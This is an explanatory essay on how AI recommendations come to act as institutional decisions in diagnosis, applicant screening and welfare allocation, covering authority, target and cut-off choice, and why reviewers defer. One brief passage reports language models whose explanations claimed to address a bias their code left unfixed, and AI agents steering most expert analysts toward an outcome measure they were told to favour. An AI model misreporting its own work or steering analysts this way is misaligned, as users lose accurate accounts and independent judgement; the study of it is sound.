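# AI recommendations as institutional decisions in diagnosis, applicant screening and resource allocation

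## What makes a recommendation an institutional decision

Hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence, and often much simpler scoring software, to assess the people whose cases they handle. The software produces a recommendation, which can be a score, rank, flag, category or proposed action concerning one person. Formally, the recommendation is advice that a clinician, recruiter or official (the reviewer) weighs before deciding. In practice, many institutions routinely act on it as if it were their own decision, so it determines who gets treatment, an interview or help from the state. A recommendation used this way is a quasi-institutional decision.

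At an urban safety-net facility, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, researchers ran a model called Mirai on screening mammograms to estimate each woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. According to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026), the model flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk, and the facility offered those women an immediate reading and, where needed, further tests the same day.

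In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer receives 1,000 applications for one post, and its software ranks one applicant 400th. The recruiters read the top 50 files, fill the post and send everyone else a rejection.

The third case comes from Poland, where job centres used a scoring program between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that people in one group, profile III, no longer had to look for work, but they had no right to join the regular training and employment programmes and had almost no alternatives.

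In each of these cases, it is not obvious who made the decision. Staff at the clinic still had to read the mammograms. No recruiter formed an opinion of the applicant ranked 400th. In Poland, a caseworker made the final decision on each profile, but nearly always accepted the program's proposal.

### Standing and office

An institutional decision changes a person's official standing, while an opinion does not. A neighbour may think a man is too ill to work, and may be right, but the neighbour's opinion has no official effect. When a doctor signs the certificate, the man is on sick leave and his employer owes him certain things, even though his health has not changed. The doctor's signature has this effect because the doctor holds a recognised role with the power to change the man's standing.

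The philosopher John Searle explained this power by collective acceptance that one thing counts as another in a given context. A piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill because people accept it as one, not because of its physical make-up. Searle called the result of such acceptance a status function, and held that status functions always carry rights, duties, permissions or authorisations. "Patient", "rejected applicant" and "entitled claimant" are statuses of this kind.

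The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of who holds authority in a modern organisation. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that rules distribute the authority to give commands among fixed offices and strictly limit it. An office outlasts the person who holds it. Higher offices supervise lower ones, which gives people a regular way to appeal, and officials conduct their work through written files.

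A model's output is a number or a label. Because the model holds no office, a risk score of 7 per cent changes nobody's rights until a person with the power to change them acts, or until the institution lets the score count as that act. Scholars disagree about how to describe the model's role. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI systems as actors, holds that they structure people's choices and so function as decision-makers even where humans formally keep final authority. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, give a more careful account. They argue that an output can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, but the system never holds authority as a human role-holder does, and responsibility stays with the people and organisations that set up and run the arrangement. On this account, which fits Searle and Weber better, the institution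 makes the decision by letting an output count as its own act.

### Three tests

That answer needs a way of telling when an institution has let this happen. A recommendation works as the institution's decision when it passes three tests:

- **Effect:** the output changes what happens to the person.
- **Routine:** the institution acts on the output as a matter of course.
- **Burden:** a reviewer who departs from the output has to justify doing so, while a reviewer who follows it does not.

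Having an effect is far too weak a criterion on its own, since any information that reaches a clinician may change something. Requiring that the recommendation also be routinely followed still includes too many cases. Suppose the doctors on a ward follow an outside specialist's advice 99 times in 100 because they check it each time and find it sound. The doctors are still making the decisions, however reliable the specialist is. Searle similarly argued that although everyone drives on the right, the practice creates nothing like the rights and duties that come with property. The burden test checks whether a recommendation creates such a duty.

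Yasseri and colleagues compare two workplaces where software recommends how to divide up work, which differ mainly in the burden on employees who disagree with it. In the first, a human manager has the last word and any employee may object to a recommendation. In the second, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must give a reason to depart from them. The software can be identical in both, but it has more influence in the second. Yasseri and colleagues therefore distinguish authority from trust (whether people think the system is competent), reliance (whether they use its output) and legitimacy (whether they think the arrangement is proper). For example, an employee may have to follow a system they thoroughly distrust.

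A printed triage protocol could also pass all of these tests, so they are not specific to AI. They describe only practice and do not determine whether a court would call the output a decision or whether the institution has any right to act on it.

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a small interview study, has a counterpart to the burden test. The researchers interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had used a decision-support system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and the other five, whom the study classes as "management", used software that scheduled staff, allocated resources or recommended decisions. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers coded the transcripts and compared the cases on four points: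 who made the decision that counted, who could change or challenge it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when things went wrong.

They found that the software played three roles. As an *assistant*, it suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies to doctors, who still made the decision and were accountable for it. As an *arbiter*, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to the customer. As a *manager*, it directed work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action.

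"Manager" here describes a system's position in the workflow. Lee and colleagues classify a system that only recommends as a manager when the institution expects staff to follow its output and requires them to justify departures from it. With an assistant, staff evaluate and override the output as part of normal professional practice. A recruiting director gave the clearest account, saying that his team usually goes with the AI recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

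The manager role is therefore the one that matches a quasi-institutional decision. An arbiter's output is not even formally advice, because the bank has openly handed the approval to the software. The interviews also show that staff may not routinely follow a system even when departing from it is burdensome. A crew member at a multinational chain described an inspector who nags staff for ignoring the scheduling system. They comply for a while and then go back to doing what they want.

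Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each role is. The study also acknowledges that each role came mainly from one occupation, so it cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the occupation. The healthcare participants were all physicians, which may matter a good deal, because a nurse's experience reported in Scientific American looks quite different. An AI system had flagged an emergency patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following protocol, the charge nurse told a nurse named Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, a sign of failing kidneys, and warned that her body might not cope with the extra fluid, which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. The fuller text in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures,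 adds that a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, to raise the patient's blood pressure without adding volume.

The alert worked like a manager's instruction for Hart, but more like an assistant's suggestion for the physician, who could order something else. One incident doesn't show what routinely happens, but it suggests that an output's role depends on the reviewer's rank as well as on the software.

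### The three cases under the tests

The mammogram flag clearly had an effect, since women who took up the offer waited 99.1 per cent less time for their results than the comparison group. The offer also followed automatically from the flag, which meets the test of routine. Burden is harder to judge, because HealthDay does not report that anyone had to justify withholding the offer. Patients also had a say, and only 100 women consented to the faster track. The flag did not determine who had cancer. Of the 94 women who received an immediate reading, 26 went on to same-day diagnostic tests. One system can thus come close to deciding a person's place in the queue while only informing the diagnosis, so effect, routine and burden have to be assessed separately for each decision.

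Kettering General Hospital in England uses AI in a similar way for chest X-rays. The tool analyses the X-ray, and the radiology team then assesses whether to investigate further, sometimes with a CT scan during the same visit. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* cites a consultant radiographer there who said that the tool does not replace human expertise. If the team really does assess each X-ray afresh, the tool is an assistant.

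The tests are harder to apply to the applicant ranked 400th, because no reviewer opened the file, let alone followed or overrode a recommendation. The ranking still has a clear effect, and its use is clearly routine if the recruiters always stop at 50. The burden of justification falls on anyone who departs from the ranking, since a recruiter who picks number 400 will have to tell colleagues why, but one who leaves it there will not. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that authority often begins before any final decision, when the options people will consider are being formed. *AI in Everyday Life* (2026) uses the term "delegated authority" for the process in which an organisation transfers decision-making power to an automated system and then treats its outputs as binding judgements. One of that article's examples is an applicant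 who drops off a shortlist before anyone has read the application. Its longer vignettes are composites of published material, so they illustrate the pattern but do not show how common it is.

Poland is the clearest case, because caseworkers had the final choice of profile but had to justify it only if they chose differently from the program. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4 per cent, and early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, put them at just under 1 in 100. These rates probably understate caseworkers' influence, since some steered the result through the answers they entered. Niklas writes that in many areas the computer was the ultimate decision-maker, while in others its result was one part of a broader diagnosis. The same software could therefore produce quasi-institutional decisions in some areas and something closer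 to advice in others.

### Where the authority comes from

The power to decide comes from a different source in diagnosis, applicant screening and resource allocation, and this affects what an institution gives up when it defers to a model. Weber wrote of "bureaucratic authority" in government and "management" in business, but he thought the label made no difference to the character of bureaucracy, and it may make little difference to the clerk.

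In medicine, authority comes from professional judgement. A doctor's word counts because the doctor is trained and licensed, and because colleagues expect the doctor to have thought about the patient. A radiologist in the study by Lee and colleagues said of his field, "We make the final call". A clinician who passes on an alert without judging it still has the title, but is no longer exercising the judgement that gave others a reason to defer to it.

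Unlike a hospital's authority, an employer's right to choose whom it hires does not depend on exercising judgement. Within limits such as discrimination law, it may choose well or badly. An employer that shortlists applicants by a ranking alone is still using that right, perhaps carelessly, so the complaint that nobody exercised judgement has less force against it than against a hospital.

Public officials have only the powers that the law gives them. In Poland a statute created the three profiles, and a ministerial regulation listed the factors that went into them, including the types of personal data. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the statute itself should have specified those data. Caseworkers could not have fixed this defect, however careful they were, because it lay in the scheme's legal basis.

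### Accountability

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others must accept or act on. Accountability is what the holder of that right owes in return. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition breaks down into four things to look for in any given case:

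- who answers (an official, say, or a whole agency);
- to whom (a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office, a journalist);
- about what conduct;
- with what possible consequence, from a fine or a disciplinary measure to bad publicity.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it an actor is only handing over information. He denies that transparency amounts to accountability for a similar reason, because an agency can publish its scoring rules without any particular forum ever examining them. His actors are people and organisations. A model could not take their place, since nobody can oblige it to justify itself or make it bear a consequence.

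Workers may still have to answer for outcomes after authority over the decision has shifted to an AI system. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry" and saw it most clearly among bank staff. One banker said of loan refusals, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer had no explanation for a client whose friend, in very similar circumstances, had received the opposite answer.

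The burden test describes a one-sided version of the same relationship. A Polish caseworker who overrode the program had to give reasons, and according to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, with an actor, a forum, a duty to justify and a possible penalty. A caseworker who accepted the program's profile did not have to give reasons, although accepting it was equally a decision about the unemployed person.

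## How the target and the cut-off settle cases in advance

The recommendation a doctor or caseworker receives results from a series of choices that other people made months or years earlier. Those choices largely determine how the institution will treat a case before it arrives.

A hospital programme might offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs, and aim to find those in greatest need. No database records need directly, so a developer picks a measurable substitute, such as the next year's medical spending. This substitute is the target. A model learns from old records which kinds of patients went on to have high spending, and gives each new patient a score. A score above the hospital's cut-off triggers an action, such as enrolment.

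### From an aim to a target

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons institutions use stand-ins. Sometimes nobody can observe the real quantity, such as all the crime people commit. In other cases an institution could measure it, but practical barriers make that difficult, as with assessing every patient's health needs in detail. The second reason is harder to defend, because the institution could pay for better data.

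A target can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people tend to live further from work and lose more time to traffic jams and unreliable public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the target counts against them even when they do the job better in other respects.

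Old records also contain the effects of old decisions. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a child-welfare hotline whose staff need to know how much danger a child faces if nobody investigates. The agency's records include children who did well because it investigated and helped them. A model trained on all the records can therefore rate similar children as low-risk, and the agency may then turn away the families who would respond best to its services. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X, but the model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the agency's past decisions. One remedy is to train only on cases in which the agency did not intervene. This works only if the records capture everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and if the agency left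 some children of every kind without intervention.

### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of having a disease, and the hospital can treat or wait. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a missed case, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The hospital should treat when

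p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. An example with 100 patients who all score exactly 0.10, ten of whom are ill, shows why. Treating everyone produces 90 false alarms with a harm of 1 each, for a total of 90. Treating no one produces ten misses with a harm of 9 each, which also totals 90. Above 0.10, treating patients does less harm on average than not treating them.

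*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to donated kidneys, which can either stay in the normal sequence of offers or be diverted out of it. If wrongly diverting a kidney is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it in sequence, the kidney stays whenever the probability that it belongs there is at least 0.10. If wrongly diverting it is only half as bad, the probability has to be at least two-thirds. A kidney with a probability of 0.5 would therefore stay in sequence under the first ratio and be diverted under the second.

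The formula needs calibrated scores, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) states this assumption when it derives the cut-off from the value of each possible outcome. If scores are calibrated, about 10 per cent of people who score 0.10, for example, turn out to have the condition. If 20 per cent of them do, a hospital with a cut-off of 0.10 will fail to treat some people it ought to treat by its own weighing of the outcomes.

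According to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), practitioners in many settings skip this weighing and choose the cut-off on predictive performance alone, for example by requiring the model to catch a minimum share of true cases. Their choice still gives each kind of error a relative weight because, by the same formula, a cut-off of t is right only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off of 0.5 weights the two errors equally, and one of 0.02 weights a miss 49 times as heavily as a false alarm.

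### When the money runs out

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people and wants to help the 1,200 who score above 0.10, but has money for only 500. It helps the 500 people with the highest scores, so the working cut-off rises to the 500th highest score, say 0.22.

A woman who scores 0.15 is among the 700 left out. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, refusing her has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, while helping her has an expected loss of 0.85. The agency's own rule favours helping her, but she goes without because of the budget. Her file shows only a score below the cut-off, which looks like a finding about her. She would have received help with the same score if fewer people with high scores had applied that year.

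The new cut-off of 0.22 also conflicts with the agency's values, because it implies that a miss is only about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which nobody at the agency believes.

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) set the cut-off at either the institution's preferred level or the lowest level its capacity allows, whichever is higher. The preferred cut-off balances missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups. In experiments on several high-stakes data sets, capacity determined the final cut-off in more than 80 per cent of the configurations they tried. In such cases, an institution can change how much weight it gives fairness and still end up with the same cut-off. The 80 per cent figure depends on the capacity limits they tested, so it does not show how often real budgets determine the cut-off.

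Ranking people by risk also assumes that those at highest risk would gain most from help. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated an emergency department with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. Allocating the slots and beds by expected benefit produced 18 to 25 per cent more benefit than giving them to patients above a fixed risk cut-off, with equally accurate predictions. The direction of this result was predictable, because the simulation compared the policies on benefit and only one was designed to maximise it. The simulation still shows that an institution can change who gets help without changing the predictions.

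### Predicting cost in place of need

The hospital programme described above was real. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. They worked with a large academic hospital and had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

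The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it gave primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolment. Doctors received no prompt about patients with lower scores.

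The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to unequal care. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were.

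To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' recorded health in the year that the score was supposed to forecast, information that no working model would have.

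In a second experiment, the researchers examined what a developer could have achieved by choosing another target. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
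| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only modestly in predictive performance, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. The doctors' discretion made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

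The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace future cost as the algorithm's target with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Cost had been an understandable target, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

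Later research has treated the case as an example of a general problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would have cleared the model, because cost was a reliable and well-measured quantity. That is true of validation against cost, the model's target, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with health, which a hospital with good records could also do. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues that checking a model against only one stand-in is risky even if the stand-in is acceptable, because a model that passes may also be good at predicting something impermissible, such as race.

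Extra information can improve a model's predictions of the target while worsening its predictions of the quantity the target stands for, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. In their example, two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch more of the offences that people commit, so this person has probably committed fewer. Adding neighbourhood to the model correctly raises this person's forecast of future arrests, but wrongly suggests more future crime if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour.

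Other researchers have tried to detect a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same three candidate targets and reports that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the least biased target.

### Rules and forms did this too

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (May 2026), Eugene Yu Ji argues that once need has become a predicted cost and merit a score, an AI system has already helped determine, before a case arrives, which futures an institution will recognise and support. "Opting" is the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit's word for facing a transformative choice that is hard to reverse, knowing that another life is being given up. The illusion arises when people appear to choose in this way, but a system they cannot examine has already presented one path as the realistic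 or responsible one. On this view, telling rejected people what they would have to change to qualify comes too late, because it leaves the target unquestioned.

One objection is that rules and forms have always settled cases in advance, as age limits, pass marks and lists of recognised diseases do. Ji accepts part of this, granting that families, teachers, institutions and markets have always shaped what people aim for. But Ji sees something new in "algorithmic compression", in which AI turns many loose, revisable influences into a single fast pathway that looks settled before anyone has had time to test it.

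The reply is right about the mechanism, since a cut-off of 0.10 settles cases in advance just as an age limit of 65 does. It is weaker on visibility. Someone refused a pension at 64 can read the age limit, check that the clerk applied it correctly and campaign to change it. A patient passed over under the cost model would have struggled to find out that the hospital was ranking people by spending. But a confidential points system on paper would hide just as much, and publishing a model's target and cut-off makes it more like an ordinary rule. A single explicit target may also be easier to correct than the habits of thousands of clerks, as the 84 per cent reduction suggests.

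There is less evidence for compression. Ji's argument is conceptual and opens with the examples of a poet whom a chatbot misled about a publishing contract and a student choosing a degree. A patient below the 55th percentile had no illusion of choosing, because nobody had offered a choice. The idea fits the doctors better. They appeared to choose whom to enrol, but the hospital prompted them to consider only patients whose scores had already passed the cut-off.

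### Who chooses, and who approves

The vendor chose the target in the US programme, but elsewhere a data team often makes the choice. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had picked targets. Most worked backwards from the data they already had. They wanted a target that captured the real aim, but it also had to be predictable, simple, affordable and usable in other places.

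The interviewees were often more willing to compromise on how well the target captured the aim than on predictive performance. One used a fixed minimum score on a standard accuracy measure to decide whether a project should go ahead. Another, working on complications of diabetes, switched the target from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. This was a demonstration project, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic. A third proposed a grade average above 3.0 as the target for a university admissions model because other teams had used it. A target can spread between institutions this way without anyone in charge examining it.

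Managers also influence the choice, sometimes just by being hard to convince. One interviewee gave up a richer measure of student engagement because product managers and engineers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their beliefs about new features. Clinicians may help choose the cut-off because they know what the hospital can do for patients above it. Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees from their own professional networks, so their interviews do not measure how common each practice is. But the five criteria they identified do not include approval by someone with formal authority.

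Language models have also begun to make some of these choices. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training, and checked whether the code allowed for the effects of past decisions. Without guidance, the newest models, from September 2026, did so in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses, 2 per cent of healthcare responses and 78 per cent of job-training responses. In 57 per cent of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. When the prompt explained in plain language how intervention affects outcomes, the newest models wrote code that allowed for these effects at least 99 per cent of the time.

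The newest models can therefore handle this problem if an analyst raises it, but it is less certain that analysts will. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour a particular outcome measure, and 92 per cent of the expert analysts working with them chose it.

Public agencies sometimes need formal approval for such choices, as the Polish job centres did for their profiles. An employer that buys a ranking tool may have no similar procedure. Whoever signs the contract accepts the vendor's target along with the software, perhaps without knowing what the target is.

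## Why people who may overrule a recommendation often follow it

Even when the target and cut-off have largely decided a case, the output usually goes to a reviewer who may reject it, but many reviewers seldom do. Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4 profiles in 100. The program may have been more accurate than they were, or they may have barely looked at its proposals. They may also have noticed mistakes but let them pass because a correction required a justification and could cause trouble with a supervisor.

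An institution should mostly let staff follow software that is more accurate than they are. If staff aren't checking the recommendations, training or a better interface might help. Neither will do much for a caseworker who knows that a profile is wrong but is afraid to change it.

### Trust in a better judge

Doctors sometimes follow software's advice less than they should. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.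 The physicians would probably have done better on these cases by copying its answers.

Many clinicians don't consult decision-support tools at all. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review in which clinicians used them in only 34.2 per cent of the events where they were available. Meyer also reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the two alone.

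That is an argument for deferring to good software in general, but it doesn't show that a reviewer should defer every time. The nurse in the sepsis incident knew that her patient had a dialysis catheter. A reviewer who knows a relevant fact that the model lacks can reasonably overrule its recommendation, even if the model is right more often than she is.

### Checking too little

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Good software may contribute to it by making checking feel like wasted effort. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua, who called the effect "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality system, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when both had a higher-quality one.

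People also defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review reports that showing the reasons for an output doesn't consistently reduce the bias toward deferring and occasionally makes people trust a wrong answer more.

### When departing costs more than following

Blame can change what a reviewer does without changing what she believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. An institution designs an algorithm that recommends either a safe or a risky action. The reviewer combines the recommendation with her own information and chooses an action, and the outcome is then good or bad. Their main example is a judge who can jail a defendant (safe) or grant bail (risky). The outcome is bad if the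 defendant commits a crime or fails to appear in court.

The judge can make two mistakes. Playing safe when the outcome would have been good costs c_I, and taking the risk when the outcome is bad costs c_II. If she cares only about these costs, she takes the risk whenever the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II).

This is the formula that gave the hospital its cut-off, applied now to the reviewer's own estimate.

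McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for mistakes that go against the recommendation. A reviewer who takes the risk after a "safe" recommendation suffers an extra Δ_II if the outcome is bad. One who plays safe after a "risky" recommendation suffers an extra Δ_I if the risk would have paid off. Her limit now depends on what the algorithm recommended:

- after "safe", c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II), which is lower than p*;
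- after "risky", (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I), which is higher than p*.

Both shifts push her towards the recommendation.

Suppose a doctor wants to send a patient home, but the software recommends keeping him in overnight. Let c be the loss from keeping him in needlessly, L the loss if he comes to harm at home, and D the extra blame if that happens after an override. With c = 1 and L = 4, the doctor should send him home if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Adding the extra blame, with D = 5, lowers the limit to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 0.10.

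Suppose that the doctor has already taken the software's warning into account and puts the chance of harm at 0.15. If harm after discharge counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary stay as a loss of 1, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4, or 0.60, and keeping him in has one of 0.85 × 1, or 0.85. The doctor should therefore send him home. But if the prospect of blame raises the loss from harm to 9, the expected loss of sending him home becomes 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, and the doctor keeps him in, while still believing that the chance of harm is 0.15.

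Paperwork can have the same effect. In a variant of the model, every override places a burden d on the reviewer, whether or not it turns out badly. The limit after a "safe" recommendation is then (c − d)/(c + L). In the example, a burden of just 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.20 to 0.10, as much as a blame of 5 does, because the doctor bears it every time she overrides. If d is greater than 1, she keeps the patient in even when she is certain that he would be fine at home. The Polish rule that caseworkers had to justify corrections imposed this kind of burden.

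McLaughlin and Spiess attribute the extra penalty for a wrong override partly to institutions. Overrides that end badly may trigger audits or, in medicine, lawsuits, and a manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the software also favoured the person. The penalties often differ by type of error, because few people complain about an unnecessary test and nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

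Δ_II can also have a psychological source. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a reviewer may measure her losses against the outcome of following the recommendation. If she weights such losses by a factor λ, the model gives Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. The doctor's D of 5 corresponds to λ = 2.25, so she could behave the same way at a hospital that never blamed anyone.

Interviews suggest that the prospect of being blamed for AI's errors can also discourage people from using it. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States. Legal, professional and political consequences affected whether people consulted AI at all. One interviewee from public health and welfare said that people can offer various justifications for a human mistake,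 but "If the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain".

### Withholding some recommendations

In the model, more blame makes the reviewer follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions, because she stops acting on what only she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. These results assume that the reviewer and the institution agree about c_I and c_II. If the reviewer is reckless or prejudiced, a penalty for departing from the recommendation may improve her decisions, which is presumably why some employers want one.

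If reviewers are too afraid to override a recommendation of "safe", one remedy is to have the algorithm recommend "safe" in fewer cases than it would if it were making the decision itself.

Another option is to give no recommendation in the cases where the algorithm is least certain. From a "neutral" output, the reviewer learns that the case is borderline, and she has no recommendation to overrule. In the example, the doctor's limit would return to 0.20, and a patient with a 0.15 chance of harm would go home. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, as long as the neutral output carries no blame, some version of this scheme does at least as well as the reviewer alone and the algorithm alone. They cite earlier work on a sepsis model that could return "I don't know".

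Withholding a numerical score is harder to justify because the reviewer loses information. It can improve her decisions only if she faces extra blame for mistakes made when overruling a recommendation, because the gain from letting her use her own knowledge can then exceed the loss. Withholding scores could still fail in a real hospital if staff came to read a blank field as a warning.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tests recommendations designed to complement what people already know, using an online hiring game with real payments. Participants saw each applicant's role, but only the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Some participants received the algorithm's best prediction, and others received the complementary recommendations. The second group made better decisions than the first group, unaided people and the algorithm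 alone, so Meyer's pessimistic finding about people who use decision aids does not always hold.

### What an override rate hides

Institutions often measure deference only by the share of recommendations that staff override, which is very little evidence of it. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
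|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 55 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Errors left after review | 60 | 140 |

Without any review there would be 100 errors. Reviewer A reduces the total to 60 and reviewer B raises it to 140, even though they override recommendations at the same rate. A more informative measure is how often each reviewer follows wrong recommendations, which is 55 per cent for A and 95 per cent for B. The number of correct recommendations overridden also matters, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never follow a wrong one.

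To calculate this, an institution has to know which recommendations were wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, uses the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews. The paper identifies a risk that the system will underrate applicants, and includes the later job performance of those hired among the outcomes. But if the employer rejects an applicant because the system underrated them, there is no job performance to examine.

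Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a vendor may define fairness in hiring by a statistical measure, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. Meeting one standard can mean departing from the other, so it is hard to establish that the software unduly influenced a reviewer.

People also make mistakes when they have no recommendation. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may have looked carefully and seen nothing. To tell whether people followed a recommendation or just happened to agree with it, researchers need to know what the same people, or similar ones, decide without it.

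### Doctors given wrong advice

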